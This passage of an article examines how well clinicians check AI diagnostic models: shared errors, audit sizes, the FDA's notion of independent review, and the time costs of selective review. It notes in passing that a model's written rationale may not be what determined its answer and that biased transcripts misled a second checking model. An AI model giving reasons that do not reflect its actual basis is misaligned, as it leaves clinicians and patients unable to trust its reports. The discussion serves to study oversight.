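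That limit seems too strict as a test of whether the check is useful. In this example, the clinician was right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model got wrong, so the two would catch most of each other's mistakes if they handled disagreements well. The doctors and models in Zöller and colleagues' study would also exceed the limit, but combining them still improved the results. A hospital can't assume independence when the ratio is high, but the number of serious errors the two share matters more to patients. Amoei and colleagues do recommend a separate, tighter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

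Few audits would be large enough to meet their standard. Even if the errors were independent, the pair in this example would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. If serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 would include only about ten such cases.

The audit also measures what the clinician could catch when working alone, so Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating it with clinicians who are using the model. They also recommend a new audit after any important change to the model, because a more accurate version can still let more errors past the clinician. Suppose an update lowers the model's error rate from 7.5% to 5% but raises the share of cases in which both the model and the clinician are wrong from 1.5% to 3%. Twice as many errors would then get past a clinician who caught all the others, even though the model made fewer overall.

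The reference diagnosis has to be independent too. If evaluators take it from a discharge note whose author had seen the model's answer, a mistake shared by the author and the model could be counted as a correct diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published this kind of comparison for its own patients.

### What the FDA means by independent review

US law also relies on clinicians to review software independently, but in a weaker sense of "independently". The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

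*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this criterion. The guidance is not binding, and a product that fails the criterion isn't banned but remains subject to regulation as a device. The FDA recommends that developers state in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, and what data and clinical studies support it. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected information. In the Kaposi case, this might have meant a warning that the detailed treatment history was missing.

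Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation properly. The FDA also notes that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA presentation about the guidance, gives a program that alerts doctors to strokes or sepsis as an example of regulated software. But a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results could avoid device regulation if it meets the other criteria and a clinician reviews and finalises its output. This could include some systems in which a single language model reads the record.

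A clinician could satisfy the FDA's idea of independent review by reading the model's diagnosis and then its reasons. This isn't independent validation as defined here, because the clinician starts from the model's conclusion and sees the evidence the model selected. The review can still catch some mistakes. For example, a doctor who knows that transplant patients take co-trimoxazole might question the model's inference of HIV from that drug. But a rationale can't include the result of a test the model never requested, and the written reasons may not be what determined the answer.

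Well-argued reasoning often came with incomplete or wrong diagnoses in OncoRounds, and biased transcripts misled the second model in Zuo and colleagues' study. Doctors may notice more than that model did, but a doctor would be a more independent check if they read the record and committed to a diagnosis before reading the model's rationale.

The criterion also concerns what developers intend their software to let clinicians do, not whether clinicians do it. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations as intended.

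The rules for language models may change. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the risks and benefits of these systems. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 responses to the paper. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper classifies devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Neither criterion measures whether the clinician and the model make the same mistakes.

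### The cost in time and the case for selective review

Having a doctor diagnose every patient independently of the model takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors spent an average of 688 seconds on each case when they went first and 631 seconds when the model went first. This 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. At 688 seconds each, 1,000 cases would take about 190 hours, and real records are usually longer than the trial's case descriptions.

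Using a model doesn't clearly save enough time to offset the time spent checking its output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found that working with a model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, with a margin of error from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, a difference that was also within the margin of error.

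One way to reduce doctors' workload is to have them review only some patients. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI handle the cases in which it is confident and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. This could save a lot of time, but it is most likely to miss self-reinforcing errors, because they make the model more confident. Checking whether repeated runs agree doesn't solve this, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Qwen3-8B sometimes did.

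Clinicians should therefore review some cases regardless of the model's confidence. Amoei and colleagues suggest reviewing patients with rare, unusual or severe illness, as well as answers that cite unsupported sources or accept an unsafe assumption in the question. Under these rules, a clinician would probably have reviewed the Kaposi case, because the man's illness was unusual and serious.

Zöller and colleagues suggest saving the second doctor's time instead. One doctor and a group of models would diagnose every patient, and a second doctor would step in only if they disagreed or the first doctor was unsure. With the error rates in Amoei and colleagues' example, 140 to 155 of every 1,000 patients would need a second doctor because of disagreements, depending on how often the first doctor and the model made different mistakes on the same patient. At the speed of the doctors in the trial,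 the second doctors would spend 27 to 30 hours on these patients, on top of the first doctors' 190. Up to 15 patients would still have a wrong diagnosis that nobody questioned.

Under either plan, a hospital would also need to review a random sample of the patients its rules did not select. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether their diagnoses were right or the rules were missing errors. If 2% of those diagnoses were wrong, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error.
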